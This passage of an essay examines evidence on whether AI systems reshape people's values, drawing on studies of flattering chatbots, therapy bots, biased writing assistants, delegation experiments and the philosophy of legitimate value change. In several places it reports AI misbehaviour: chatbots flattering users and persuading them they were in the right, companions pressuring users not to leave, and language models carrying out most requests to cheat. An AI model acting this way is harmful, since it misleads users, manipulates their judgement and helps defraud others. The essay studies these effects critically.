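Someone who thinks she did nothing wrong has little reason to apologise, however much she values kindness. If a chatbot persuades Dana that her sister was unreasonable, Dana may refuse to make the first move even though she values loyalty as much as before. The experiments measured how far people thought they were in the right and how willing they were to act on that judgement.

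If Dana's values had changed, she would be less willing to apologise in other conflicts, even when she knew she was at fault, or she would give less weight to caring and dependability on Schwartz's questionnaire. Researchers could test for this by having people discuss one conflict with a chatbot and then asking them weeks later about an unrelated one in which the facts were not in dispute. Cheng and colleagues asked only about the conflict that people had just discussed, so their results cannot show whether the effect carries over to other conflicts or how long it lasts.

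Changes in conduct may still lead to changes in values. A missed apology can end a friendship, and people may then adjust their priorities to a life with fewer friends. People also like to see their actions and values as consistent. Someone who has refused to apologise ten times could come to think of herself as a person who doesn't back down, and to admire that. This route from repeated advice to changed values is plausible, but it has several steps, and the experiments tested only the first.

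### What trials of purpose-built chatbots measure

Some chatbots made for treatment have been tested in trials. The best-known trial tested Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College trained on example conversations written by experts. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder either to use Therabot for four weeks or to wait.

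Symptoms improved more with the chatbot. Among people with depression, scores on a 27-point scale fell by an average of 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list. People used Therabot for about six hours on average, and the benefits remained four weeks after the main treatment period. But people on a waiting list know they are not getting treatment, so the comparison cannot separate the chatbot's own effect from the effects of attention or of expecting to improve. Staff also monitored the conversations for safety, which does not happen for most people who confide in a chatbot at home.

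The trial did not use a values questionnaire such as Schwartz's. Its closest measure was a standard one of the therapeutic alliance, which covers the bond between client and therapist and how far they agree on the goals and tasks of treatment. Participants rated their alliance with Therabot about as highly as people typically rate their alliance with a human therapist. A high score means that people felt they and the chatbot were working towards the same goals, but it does not show what those goals were or whether they came from the participants or the chatbot.

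In 2017, Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile also focused on symptoms when they tested Woebot, an earlier chatbot that followed scripted rules, with 70 students over two weeks. They measured depression, anxiety and mood. Measuring symptoms is reasonable for a treatment, since people seek help because they feel bad, but a trial could show a clear success and miss a change in what patients care about.

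Suppose two people with depression each improve by six points on a depression scale. One starts seeing friends again, and the other decides that friends were the problem and stops feeling guilty about avoiding them. Their scores wouldn't distinguish these outcomes, so researchers would have to ask participants about their relationships and general priorities before treatment, when it ends and some months later. Asking friends or relatives would also help, because they may notice changes that the patient does not.

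### Helping people act on values they already hold

There is a good case that therapy-style chatbots can help people live by their own values. This is largely the aim of acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT), which the psychologist Steven Hayes and colleagues developed in the 1980s. Clients describe what matters to them, learn to put up with unpleasant thoughts and feelings instead of organising their lives around avoiding them, and take small steps in the direction they have chosen. In ACT, a value is a direction, such as being a loving sister, while a goal can be completed, such as ringing her brother on Sunday.

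A chatbot using this approach could ask Dana what kind of sister she wants to be and what stops her from ringing, without deciding whether she was right about the birthday dinner. If she is avoiding the call out of shame, it could help her ring while she still feels ashamed. Her behaviour would then change to fit values she already held. Unlike a flattering chatbot, it would also have a reason to bring up her sister's point of view, if Dana has said that her sister matters to her.

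Even asking about values can influence the answers. A list of examples draws attention to the values it includes, and a follow-up question encourages the client to say more about one answer than another, as Rogers's warmth apparently did. A chatbot trained on people's approval might also learn which statements of values lead to pleasant conversations and steer clients towards making them.

Suppose Dana rates the importance of caring for her family at 6 out of 7, but rates how well she lives up to it at only 2. The four-point gap makes her unhappy. Treatment could close the gap by helping her act more caringly, which would raise the second rating to 6, or by persuading her that family matters less, which would lower the first to 2. She might feel better either way. A trial that measured only distress, or only the size of the gap, would score the two outcomes the same, so researchers need to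 report the two ratings separately.

Even a change in the first rating can be hard to interpret, because depression affects what people say they want. A depressed man who has lost interest in his children may rate family low, then much higher after treatment. He and his relatives would probably say he had recovered the values he always held. If a chatbot treated his answers during the depression as final, it would help him avoid the people he loves. Therapists face the same difficulty. Bascuñán and colleagues describe a recurring dilemma between respecting a client's choices and doing what seems good for the client, and they found that therapists understood client autonomy in several different ways.

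### The product and its incentives

Cheng and colleagues studied flattery in general chatbots, while the Dartmouth researchers tested treatment with Therabot, a chatbot designed for particular conditions. A good result for Therabot is therefore weak evidence that a general chatbot is safe as a counsellor, and flattery in general chatbots does not prove that Therabot flatters its users.

A purpose-built tool can have a defined aim, a planned course of treatment and clinicians who check what it does, but a general chatbot has none of these unless its maker adds them. A conversation with a general chatbot may also move from editing a message to judging the person who will receive it, so users may not notice when they have started asking for counselling.

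Some chatbot "psychologists" are general models given a professional title. On Character.AI, where users create characters for others to talk to, a character called Psychologist had received 78 million messages by January 2024, the BBC journalist Joe Tidy reported. A psychology student first made it for personal use. A professional title could make flattery more powerful by making the advice seem more objective. The evidence for this is indirect, because Cheng and colleagues did not randomise how objective the adviser seemed, and labelling a reply as human or AI did not change its effect on people's judgements.

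The way any of these products is paid for can reward keeping users over treating them. Suppose an app costs $10 a month. If it helps a user recover and she leaves after three months, it earns $30. If it makes her evenings a little easier without solving the problem, she may stay for a year and pay $120. Human therapists also lose income when a client recovers, but a therapist with a waiting list can give the hour to someone else. An app can serve both people at once, so it doesn't need one to leave before it can take on the other. An insurer or employer could reverse the incentive by paying for recovery, or strengthen it by paying for each monthly user.

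Some companies resist the incentive to keep people talking. Flourish, for example, let users say goodbye without pressure. But purpose-built products can struggle to compete with general chatbots. Woebot's maker closed its app in June 2025, and its founder, Alison Darcy, told the health news site STAT that the main reason was the cost and difficulty of getting authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration. General chatbots that do not claim to treat an illness have mostly avoided that process, although some US states now restrict AI therapy. Someone looking for help is therefore likely to find a general chatbot before one that researchers have tested as a treatment.

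## Does working with AI change what people care about at work?

Feeds, companions and counselling apps can often earn more when people use them more, but employers buy workplace AI to save time and money. Chatbots used at work may still flatter people, since many have learned from users' approval. But changes in what people care about at work come from the employer's choice of which tasks to hand over and how much to expect from staff afterwards, and seldom from engagement. The review *Artificial Intelligence and Employee Innovation* (2026) describes how AI can free time for creative thinking, or bring higher output targets and closer monitoring.

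Jobs can affect values. In Schwartz's example, workers who have freedom of choice come to value self-direction more. An AI system might therefore make someone value self-direction less if it takes over her decisions, or more if it takes over her paperwork. But the evidence so far is mostly about smaller and quicker changes than these.

| Possible change | Kind of AI studied | What researchers measured |
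|---|---|---|
| Adopting opinions from suggested wording | Autocomplete | Views on public issues just after writing |
| Feeling less responsible for delegated acts | Simple programs and chatbots acting on someone's behalf | Cheating for small sums |
| Losing interest in unaided work | Chatbots that write text | Motivation, boredom and meaning, minutes later |
| Copying a machine's manner | Customer service chatbots and robots | Nothing yet; related experiments measured how people see and treat staff |

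Only the experiments on delegation come close to AI agents, and even there the machine had one short task to do.

### Writing with an assistant

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested whether autocomplete suggestions change what a writer thinks. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest were split into two groups and had an assistant, based on the language model GPT-3, that suggested a continuation whenever they paused. In one group, the researchers had instructed the assistant to argue that social media is good for society, and in the other, that it is bad.

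The favourable assistant roughly doubled how often people argued that social media is good, and the critical one roughly doubled how often they argued the opposite. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Opinions shifted by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one.

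Some people probably accepted suggestions just to finish sooner. The assistant had the most influence on posts that people wrote in under 160 seconds, but it also influenced posts that took four to six minutes. On average, people wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026) extended this to other subjects, including the death penalty, standardised tests in education and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. It reported two experiments with 2,582 people. When one participant typed "In my view", for instance, the assistant added that the death penalty should be illegal because it breaches the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who had the assistant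 ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who did not. About three quarters of those who had the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

Warning people that the assistant was biased did not reduce the effect, whether the warning came before or after they wrote. The assistant also changed attitudes more than similar suggestions that people read as fixed text, so the influence can't come only from the arguments being fresh in people's minds. In an early version of the paper, Williams-Ceci and colleagues attributed the influence partly to people working the assistant's views into their own writing. But Science News reports that even participants who accepted no suggestions moved towards the assistant's side.

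*Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of the writing process by Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, may explain how a rejected suggestion can still affect a writer. The researchers had 19 people write with an opinionated AI assistant, then replayed each session and asked what they had been thinking. Suggestions appeared within a second or two of a pause, often before the writer had finished forming an idea. Writers then stopped looking for their own next point and judged the one on the screen. "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading," one of them said. They tended to accept whatever they broadly agreed with and adapt it afterwards. One participant who had planned to stress the benefits of social media accepted criticisms of it because they "weren't wrong".

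These writers felt in control because they could always delete a suggestion. That makes the influence hard to notice, since they were checking whether they agreed with each point, not whether they would have raised it. Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment and found that people wrote more about topics that had come up in suggestions, even in text they typed themselves. This second result is less clear because the assistant continued whatever a person had begun, so someone already writing about loneliness would also get more suggestions about it.

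All these assistants were deliberately biased, and participants took the surveys minutes after writing. The results are good evidence of a short-term change in attitudes, but we can learn little from them about values. However, the earlier kindness experiment, which included writing an essay, had an effect on values that lasted at least four weeks.

At work, an AI's writing suggestions are more likely to be about a colleague than about a political issue such as the death penalty. A manager might let an assistant make a lukewarm appraisal sound warmer, sign it, and then think better of the employee as a result. Psychologists call this self-perception, in which people infer their opinions partly from their own behaviour. Jakesch and colleagues suggest it as one explanation for their results, but nobody in these experiments wrote about a colleague. Mor Naaman, who worked on all three studies,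 writes down his own thoughts before he asks AI for help.

### Handing over a decision

A writer who uses autocomplete still sends the message, but a person who delegates a task to AI lets the machine act and may never see exactly what it did. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether delegating to AI makes people more willing to cheat.

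Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported each result, earning as many cents as the number they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who reported ten sixes earned 60. The researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to have a simple program do it, with one of three ways to instruct the program.

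| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of example reports to train it | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second experiment, 801 people took part, and those in the three program groups could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern as in the first experiment.

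The method of counting explains some of the difference. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so someone choosing at random would have looked honest about 14% of the time. But the main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the size of the reported rolls instead, and changing the labels on the dial made no difference.

The researchers suggest that people avoid cheating partly because they want to see themselves as honest. Someone who tells a program to report a one as a six can't easily deny that she is cheating, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the program to work out the details. This explanation fits the results, although the drop from 95% to 75% surprised the researchers because writing explicit rules leaves little room for denial. The results don't show that people felt less responsible. When the researchers asked about moral emotions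 at the end, they could not find a clear pattern in the answers.

The explanation also implies that people's values had not changed. If participants had stopped caring about honesty, they would not have needed the dial as an excuse and would have cheated just as much when they reported the rolls themselves. Participants in every group seem to have valued honesty about equally, but some groups found it easier to overlook. Repeated delegation might still change people's values through the wish to stay consistent, but an experiment with ten die rolls cannot test that.

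Suppose Dana uses an AI agent to answer complaints at her clothes shop. She could tell it either to refund anything that arrives damaged or to keep refunds below 2% of sales. With the second instruction, the agent may turn down a fair claim without Dana deciding to treat a customer unfairly. She may care about fairness as much as before but have fewer occasions to act on it.

Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions in ordinary language, as they would for a chatbot. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, close to the result for explicit rules. People asked for no more cheating from a machine than from a human assistant. In a similar experiment, participants could under-report their earnings to avoid a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. They intended machines to declare 82.9% of their income and human assistants 85.0%. How vague the instructions are therefore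 seems to matter more than whether a machine or a person receives them.

Across the two tasks, human assistants carried out about 25 to 40% of requests to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money, while the language models carried out about 60 to 95%. General reminders about honesty had a limited effect on most models, and a specific ban at the end of the user's instructions worked best. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer ones may refuse more often. A human assistant who refuses also makes the boss think again, so a firm that replaces its junior staff with compliant software loses that check on everyone who gives instructions.

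*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) reports that delegation made people less selfish in a game where everyone risked losing money unless the group contributed enough to a shared fund. Choosing an agent's behaviour in advance may help people stick to a cooperative plan, though it could equally help them stick to a selfish one.

Another experiment, reported in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025), tested how people treat a partner who lets a language model decide for them. Participants were about as generous and cooperative when the partner had chosen to use the model (0.53 on an index of such behaviour) as when the model had taken over at random (0.55). This counts against the idea that people behave worse when someone else delegates, but the experiment didn't test whether the person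 who delegates feels less responsible.

### Interest in the next task

People who use AI for part of a job still have to do the rest themselves. *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports four online experiments on how working with AI affects people's intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake, when they later work without it. The 3,562 participants did a task such as drafting an email or a performance review, with or without AI, and then did a different task without it.

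The AI-assisted work was often better. Performance reviews were longer and more analytical, and emails were warmer. But when people who had used AI then did a task without it, their intrinsic motivation fell by an average of 11% and their boredom rose by 20%. Those who had worked without AI throughout stayed about the same, according to the researchers' summary for managers, which the American Association for Physician Leadership reprinted.

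The researchers suggest that AI removes the demanding parts that make a task interesting and leaves people feeling less in control of it. Loss of control cannot be the whole explanation, because people's sense of control recovered on the second task while their motivation fell. A simpler possibility is that writing an email unaided feels slow to someone who has just watched a chatbot write one in seconds. They may find the work tedious by contrast without having come to dislike it.

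How people use AI also seems to matter. Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* describes a 2026 experiment with about 270 professionals in human resources, communications and management. The researchers told one group to write by hand, another to develop their own ideas with AI, and a third to copy and paste what the AI wrote. Everyone then did a second task without AI.

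Compared with writing by hand, copying and pasting from AI reduced people's sense of owning the work by nearly 20%. It reduced their confidence in their own ability, and their sense that the work was meaningful, by nearly 10%. The last two effects persisted after the second task. Working with AI on their own ideas produced no meaningful difference from writing by hand.

Yet at first, the people who copied and pasted reported enjoyment and satisfaction with the result up to 29% higher than for writing by hand. After the second task, their satisfaction was 21% lower than that of people who had written by hand both times. An employer who asks staff about a new tool soon after they start using it could therefore get a misleadingly positive answer.

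The instruction to copy and paste may have exaggerated the harm, because people in an ordinary office may paste AI text mainly when they don't care about the task, and so lose little by it. Yidan Yin, one of the researchers, thinks employers may still encourage copying unintentionally when they tell staff to maximise productivity, because copying saves the most time. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2026) found that giving people a passive role in the early stages of creative work can lower their satisfaction and the quality of the result, and suggests that better writers may be affected more.

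The copy-and-paste experiment took 20 to 30 minutes, so its "lasting" effects were only shown to last until the next task. Feeling bored by an email is also very different from caring less about achievement or one's own ideas. Schwartz's account predicts that people's values would adapt somewhat if this happened every day. Someone who no longer takes pride in her writing might come to want other things from her job. She might also become more protective of the few pieces she still writes herself.

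### The tasks people would rather keep

People mind losing a task less if they found it pointless. In *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) analysed ratings that 202 American workers gave to tasks they knew well, covering 171 tasks in total. Workers answered five questions about how pointless each task felt, such as whether anything important would change if they stopped doing it. When a task scored one standard deviation higher on pointlessness, workers' wish to hand it over to AI was 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale. They also thought more pointless tasks needed less human involvement.

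The answers varied within a single job. One nurse found ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests highly purposeful, but recording patients' vital signs less meaningful. An AI agent that took over recording these could let her spend more of her time on work she cares about, without changing what she cares about.

Some of the tasks AI can do may be ones workers want to keep. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings from the same group of workers with a patent-based index of how exposed each task is to AI. Workers associated the more exposed tasks with creativity, happiness and freedom, and the less exposed ones with emotional awareness, meeting people face to face and building relationships.

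Patents show what inventors have worked on, which may differ from what employers will introduce. If the pattern holds, though, jobs would offer fewer chances to develop one's own ideas and more chances to look after people. In Schwartz's terms, they would reward openness to change less and self-transcendence more. If workers' values follow what their jobs reward, those values might shift in the same direction. Researchers could test this prediction by surveying the same workers for several years.

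How much this matters depends on what people want from work. In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, with support from Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works. Jacobs sorted workers by their main motive and asked what they would do if they had a guaranteed income but could no longer do their job.

| Main motive | Share of workers | What most of them would do instead |
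|---|---|---|
| Purpose, learning or contribution (intrinsic) | 33% | Volunteer or care for others (57%) |
| Pay and benefits | 26% | Enjoy leisure or travel (79%) |
| Belonging and company | 23% | Volunteer or care for others (51%) |
| Recognition and prestige | 17% | Start a business, find another job or do similar work (55%) |

About a third of workers mainly value their work for its own sake. The share was similar for people with high and low incomes, and for office and manual workers. A fifth of all workers would keep their job even if offered 120% of their salary to leave it, as would nearly a quarter of those who mainly value their work for its own sake.

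"Intrinsic" means something different here than in the experiments on AI help. Jacobs asked what people look for in a job, which is close to a value, whereas Wu and colleagues measured interest in the task at hand. A teacher can be bored by an hour of marking and still teach because she believes in it. An 11% fall in interest in a task is therefore no reason to expect the 33% to shrink.

One survey result might be an early sign of people adjusting to AI. Workers who thought AI more likely to automate their job would accept less money to give it up, by two to four percentage points of salary for each standard deviation of perceived threat. The difference was larger among people who valued the work itself or the company of colleagues. Workers who felt threatened may have begun to detach themselves from jobs they expected to lose, or they may have been more pessimistic people who expected the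 worst from AI and would settle for less in any negotiation. Jacobs surveyed people only once, and notes that the data cannot show whether the perceived threat or the willingness to accept less came first.

### What happens to the time saved

*AI in the Workplace* (Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian, 2026) describes research by Lauren Waardenburg on an organisation that automated its simple customer service requests. Employees then spent more of their time giving emotional support and found the job more meaningful, which partly supports the hope that AI will take over dull work and leave people the work they value. But the simple requests had also given employees a chance to catch their breath. Without them, the work was psychologically heavier and employees were less satisfied.

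An invented example shows why the employer's targets matter. A support worker handles 24 simple requests a day at five minutes each and 16 difficult ones at 20 minutes each, which takes 440 minutes. An AI system takes over the simple requests and frees 120 minutes. With the same software, her employer could let her spend 27.5 minutes on each difficult case instead of 20, or give her six more difficult cases. The longer cases would give her more time to care for each customer. If she got more cases instead, she would work just as fast as before, with no easy ones in between, and might protect herself by caring less.

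Firms usually track output. Ranjit and colleagues cite a productivity gain of roughly 14% from generative AI in customer support, and less experienced staff resolved about 35% more issues per hour. These figures don't show whether staff had more time for the customers who needed it, or whether they still wanted to help them.

*Unlocking human potential in the AI Age* (2026) links collaboration with AI to employees' greater involvement in their jobs, partly through a stronger sense that their work is meaningful. However, this link could arise because people who already like their jobs are more willing to experiment with AI. A firm that introduces AI team by team could settle much of this by randomly choosing which teams get it first and asking everyone about their priorities beforehand and a year later.

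Workers' expectations of AI differ by occupation. Ghosh and colleagues interviewed 24 people in early 2024. Doctors and IT staff expected AI to give them better hours but feared that others would wrongly assume it did most of the work and respect them less. Waiters, cooks and bar staff expected no improvement in their hours but thought that working with AI would raise their standing. AI might therefore change who gets recognition at work without changing how much anyone values it. These were guesses about the future, and few of the restaurant workers had used AI much.

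### Talking like a chatbot

In August 2026, news reports warned that people who deal with customer service chatbots may start to behave like them. The original paper, by Selcen Ozturkcan, Inci Toral-Manson and colleagues in the journal *AI & Society*, is entirely theoretical and involved no tests on people, as Nield (2026) explained in *Interacting With AI Might Make You Act 'More Robot-Like', Researchers Warn*. A University of Birmingham press release, *Interacting with customer service AI can make people act more like robots*, said that research "has found" that humanlike robots can reshape how customers see themselves, but the paper contains no such finding.

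People unconsciously imitate whoever they are talking to, and the researchers propose that this includes chatbots, which themselves imitate people. Software also gives better answers to clear, predictable messages, so customers may drop the quirks it handles badly. Over many conversations, they might come to see themselves as the simpler person the software responds to. The researchers call this "robotoid humanness".

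Toral-Manson writes in Nautilus' *Are You in Danger of Becoming a Robot?* (2026) that people speak differently to voice assistants, write job applications for the software that screens them, and avoid certain words so that nobody mistakes their writing for a chatbot's. These are mostly deliberate changes in manner. A job applicant who fills her CV with keywords can still be just as funny with her friends. Toral-Manson expects little effect on someone who asks a chatbot 20 questions a day about train times, and more on someone who tells a chatbot about her day every night.

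The researchers propose experiments to test whether people become clearer, more consistent and more predictable over repeated conversations with AI. A good test would also record how participants talk to other people afterwards. Otherwise it could not distinguish a change in personality from skill at using a tool, such as knowing what to type into a search engine.

Experiments have tested the related question of whether humanlike machines change how people see human staff. Kim and McGill, in *AI-induced dehumanization*, found that people credit an AI system with a more humanlike mind when it seems socially and emotionally capable. The machine and real people then seem more alike, which makes real people seem less human. According to PsyPost, the five main experiments covered humanoid robots and customer service chatbots, and compared systems with high and low social and emotional abilities.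 The researchers measured people's behaviour as well as their ratings. LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* summarises the result as a tendency to treat real people as less deserving of care and respect.

This is closer to a change in values than imitation is, because caring and tolerance are both in Schwartz's circle. But it would be a change in values only if people were also colder to friends and neighbours, and if the coldness lasted beyond the encounter with the robot. The idea also goes against a common design assumption, because a company that makes its chatbot friendlier to please customers could make life harder for the human staff who take over when the chatbot fails.

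## When is a change of values caused by a machine wrong?

Friends, books, schools and jobs all change people's values, and people are often glad of it. Few would say that a good teacher wrongs a student who comes to care more about justice than about money. So a change of values can't be wrong just because a machine helped cause it. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several tests for when such a change is wrong.

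A single case makes the tests easier to compare. Suppose Dana has talked to an AI companion most evenings for a year. She used to see friends twice a week and now sees them once a month. She doesn't want to see them more often, and friendship in general now matters less to her, so her values have changed as well as her habits. She is content. No experiment on companions has shown such a change, but it is roughly what critics of these products fear.

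### Consent

Sara Megan Kay had spent years trying to get what she needed from people before she started using the companion app Replika in 2021. She calls her AI companion, Jack, her husband. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) quotes her saying that most people who choose AI for companionship "know exactly what we are getting into. We're lonely, not stupid."

Kay's account is good evidence that not all companion users are dupes. But agreeing to have a companion is different from agreeing to care less about friends. Dana chose to open the app every evening, but nobody warned her that it might change her values, and nobody could have told her reliably how likely that was.

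Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, suggest asking people for consent to the change itself. A system that could predict how a recommendation would alter someone's preferences would ask permission first, much as film ratings warn viewers about what they will see. This would work best for large, predictable effects. Dana's change came from about 300 conversations. She might have accepted each one, and she never had to choose between two ways of living.

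Consent also can't be necessary for every acceptable change of values. A novel can make people kinder without anyone asking their permission, and they would find it absurd to be asked.

### What people want to want

Ashton and Franklin's main proposal is to judge changes by people's meta-preferences, their preferences about which preferences to have. For example, a man with a guilty pleasure might enjoy a film but wish he didn't. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, so a recommender that gave him a taste for them would benefit him. People also have preferences about how they change, and they generally welcome self-development and object to manipulation.

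If Dana had wanted to become a more devoted friend, the companion moved her in a direction she didn't want to go, but the same change could be welcome if she had long wished to depend less on other people's company. Under this test, a machine can therefore acceptably help someone change in a way they wanted, and nobody else has to decide how many friends Dana should have.

But Dana may now be pleased to need people less. If so, her meta-preferences have changed too, and the test gives opposite results depending on whether we use the old ones or the new ones. Ashton and Franklin consider meta-preferences more stable than ordinary preferences, though they note that an experience such as chronic illness can change them. They also admit that a recommender could change a user's meta-preferences first and then change the preferences with the user's approval, but they leave open how easy this would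 be.

### Steering one's own change

In *Premise one*, the first essay in a series on value change, Ammann (2023) argues that human values are malleable. Ammann then judges whether a change is legitimate by how it came about rather than by whether the new values are good. *Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)* calls a change illegitimate if the person cannot direct and correct it, or if something significantly impedes their ability to do so.

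Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something, and goes to concerts until he hears it. Elsa joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. Since Daniel and Elsa end up with the same taste, the difference between them must be in how they acquired it. Finley had no view of jazz until a recommender showed Finley many videos about it. Ammann places Finley between the other two because nobody coerced Finley, but Finley didn't set out to change, and the feed served a company's interests.

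Dana's position is like Finley's, but she sought out the companion and could have deleted it on any evening. Still, if it made her feel guilty about leaving, as some companions do, or agreed with every complaint she made about a friend, it weakened her ability to notice what was happening and change course. Changing course also gets harder with time, because friends stop inviting people who never come. Whether the change in her values was legitimate depends on details that a contented user might never learn.

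Self-direction comes in degrees, and the account gives no threshold. Children direct very little of their own upbringing, but most of us don't think that makes all of it illegitimate. Ammann calls the account a starting point and wants to test it on parenting and education. An adult can also have good reason to give up control for a while, for example when someone with an addiction enters a clinic and hands over his phone. The account also rules out some changes that nearly everyone would welcome, such as pressing a button that made the whole world peaceful but left people no way to back out. Ammann accepts this, arguing that abandoning legitimacy would risk much worse.

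In a comment on the essay about illegitimate change, a researcher who worked on the "safe shifts" method for recommenders argues that even a completely benevolent company couldn't solve the problem, because nobody knows how to specify which changes are legitimate.

### Approval afterwards

Dana is content, but the usual objection to treating that as decisive comes from a fable in which a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour and stops wanting them. Philosophers call the result an adaptive preference, one that people form in response to what they can get.

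Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with adaptive preferences. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Jon Elster, who made the fable of the fox and the grapes central to the debate in 1983, was concerned with the process, in which a person gives up a wish without noticing, to escape the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. According to *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance*, a study of young people who had rejected higher education, Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum worry more about people who learn to ask for little. Deprivation can then distort people's own reports of how well they are doing. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) argues against measuring a person's good by whether such preferences are satisfied.

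If Dana's friends drifted away first and she later stopped missing them, her contentment looks like sour grapes. Elster's account fits badly if she lost interest while they were still calling her. A friend moving in next door would be a useful test, since a preference that only made the best of a loss might reverse once company was easy to get. If it didn't reverse, that would show only that the change had lasted.

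Some adaptation is sensible. A runner with a ruined knee who comes to love swimming has not fooled himself. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational, and that the person's own appraisal separates the good ones from the bad. Breakey notes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that few critics would disregard adaptive preferences entirely. When disabled people report that their lives go well, outsiders have often dismissed this as mere adaptation, though disabled people know those lives best. Kay could object in the same way to anyone who explained away her happiness.

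But a person's own judgement of the change carries less weight when a machine may have helped to form that judgement. Dana has spent a year discussing her friendships with the companion, so her view that she is better off is not independent of it. Her approval counts for something, but it would count for more if she had also discussed the change with people who had no stake in the answer.

### Approval beforehand

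A year ago, Dana would probably have been dismayed by the life she has now. We might take that judgment as the fair one, because the companion hadn't yet influenced her.

The philosopher L. A. Paul gives a reason for doubt in *Transformative Experience* (2014), which argues that some experiences teach people something they could not have known beforehand and also change what they care about. Becoming a parent is the standard example. A woman who has never wanted children can't fully know what it would be like to love her own, so her reluctance is weak evidence that she would be worse off with them. Dana's case is only partly like this, because she already knew what a life with friends was like and could have asked other users about their lives. But she couldn't know how her friends would seem to her after a year with the companion.

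Perhaps both Danas should count. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, cite a proposal by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew to weigh up the values of a person's past, present and expected future selves. Here are some invented ratings out of ten, leaving out the future:

| Who is judging | Life with friends | Life with the companion |
|---|---|---|
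| Dana a year ago | 8 | 2 |
| Dana now | 3 | 7 |

With equal weights, the life with friends scores higher, by 5.5 to 4.5. If the present Dana counts double, the life with the companion scores higher, by 5.3 to 4.7. So the answer depends on the weights and on how much the companion has changed her. If it raised her rating of 7 to a 10, the life with the companion would score higher even with equal weights, by 6 to 5.5, so a system could pass this test by changing people more.

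### What would have happened otherwise

If neither version of Dana is a reliable judge, we could compare her with the person she would have become without the companion. The "safe shifts" method makes a similar comparison for recommenders. But it can penalize welcome changes that only the system would have caused, as with the person who discovers opera through recommendations. Ashton and Franklin also raise this objection.

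We can't observe how Dana's year would have gone without the companion. She might have rung her sister, or spent the same evenings scrolling and lost her friends anyway. A randomised experiment could estimate the average effect of companions on people like her, but not the effect on Dana herself. Even if we knew that the companion caused the change, we would still have to decide whether the change was wrong.

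The values people would have without the system are also not a fully neutral baseline. A feed has to put its posts in some order. Ordering them by date favours people who post often, and ordering them alphabetically favours people whose names come early in the alphabet. Even if a company stops predicting engagement, the order it chooses will still influence what people see. A chatbot's tone raises the same problem, because a cool reply affects a lonely person just as a warm one does.

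Kanwal and Tran accept that the baseline depends on the setting, and suggest that an educational system might be compared with a human tutor. For Dana, the baseline could be no chatbot, a plain assistant, or a good friend. A good friend is the most demanding of these. A friend would probably have told her to go to the party, so a companion that only avoided discouraging her from going out would fall short.

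### The opposite risk: holding people in place

Designing a system to leave people's values exactly as it found them can also be wrong, even if the designer is being cautious. Suppose Dana's AI companion based its profile of her on an unusually withdrawn month and went on suggesting quiet evenings for years. It would have kept her from changing in ways she might have chosen.

Ammann, drawing on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, describes one way this can happen, called value collapse. Values direct people's attention, and an explicit measure narrows it. Students who chase grades notice less of what grades leave out, such as curiosity, so they become less able to see that grades are a poor measure. If Dana's app displayed a daily "connection score" that included minutes spent with the companion, the score could rise while her friendships lapsed. Ammann expects AI to make value collapse worse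 because it can pursue a stated measure more effectively and in more parts of life.

Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, built a mathematical model of a related danger, which they call value lock-in. Every simulated person has an assistant that keeps a picture of that person's values. Three things happen at each step:

- The person's values move a fraction α of the way towards the assistant's picture.
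- They also move a fraction *w* of the way towards whichever values would best suit the person's surroundings, which are themselves slowly changing.
- The assistant's picture moves a fraction λ of the way towards the person's current values, so it is always a little out of date.

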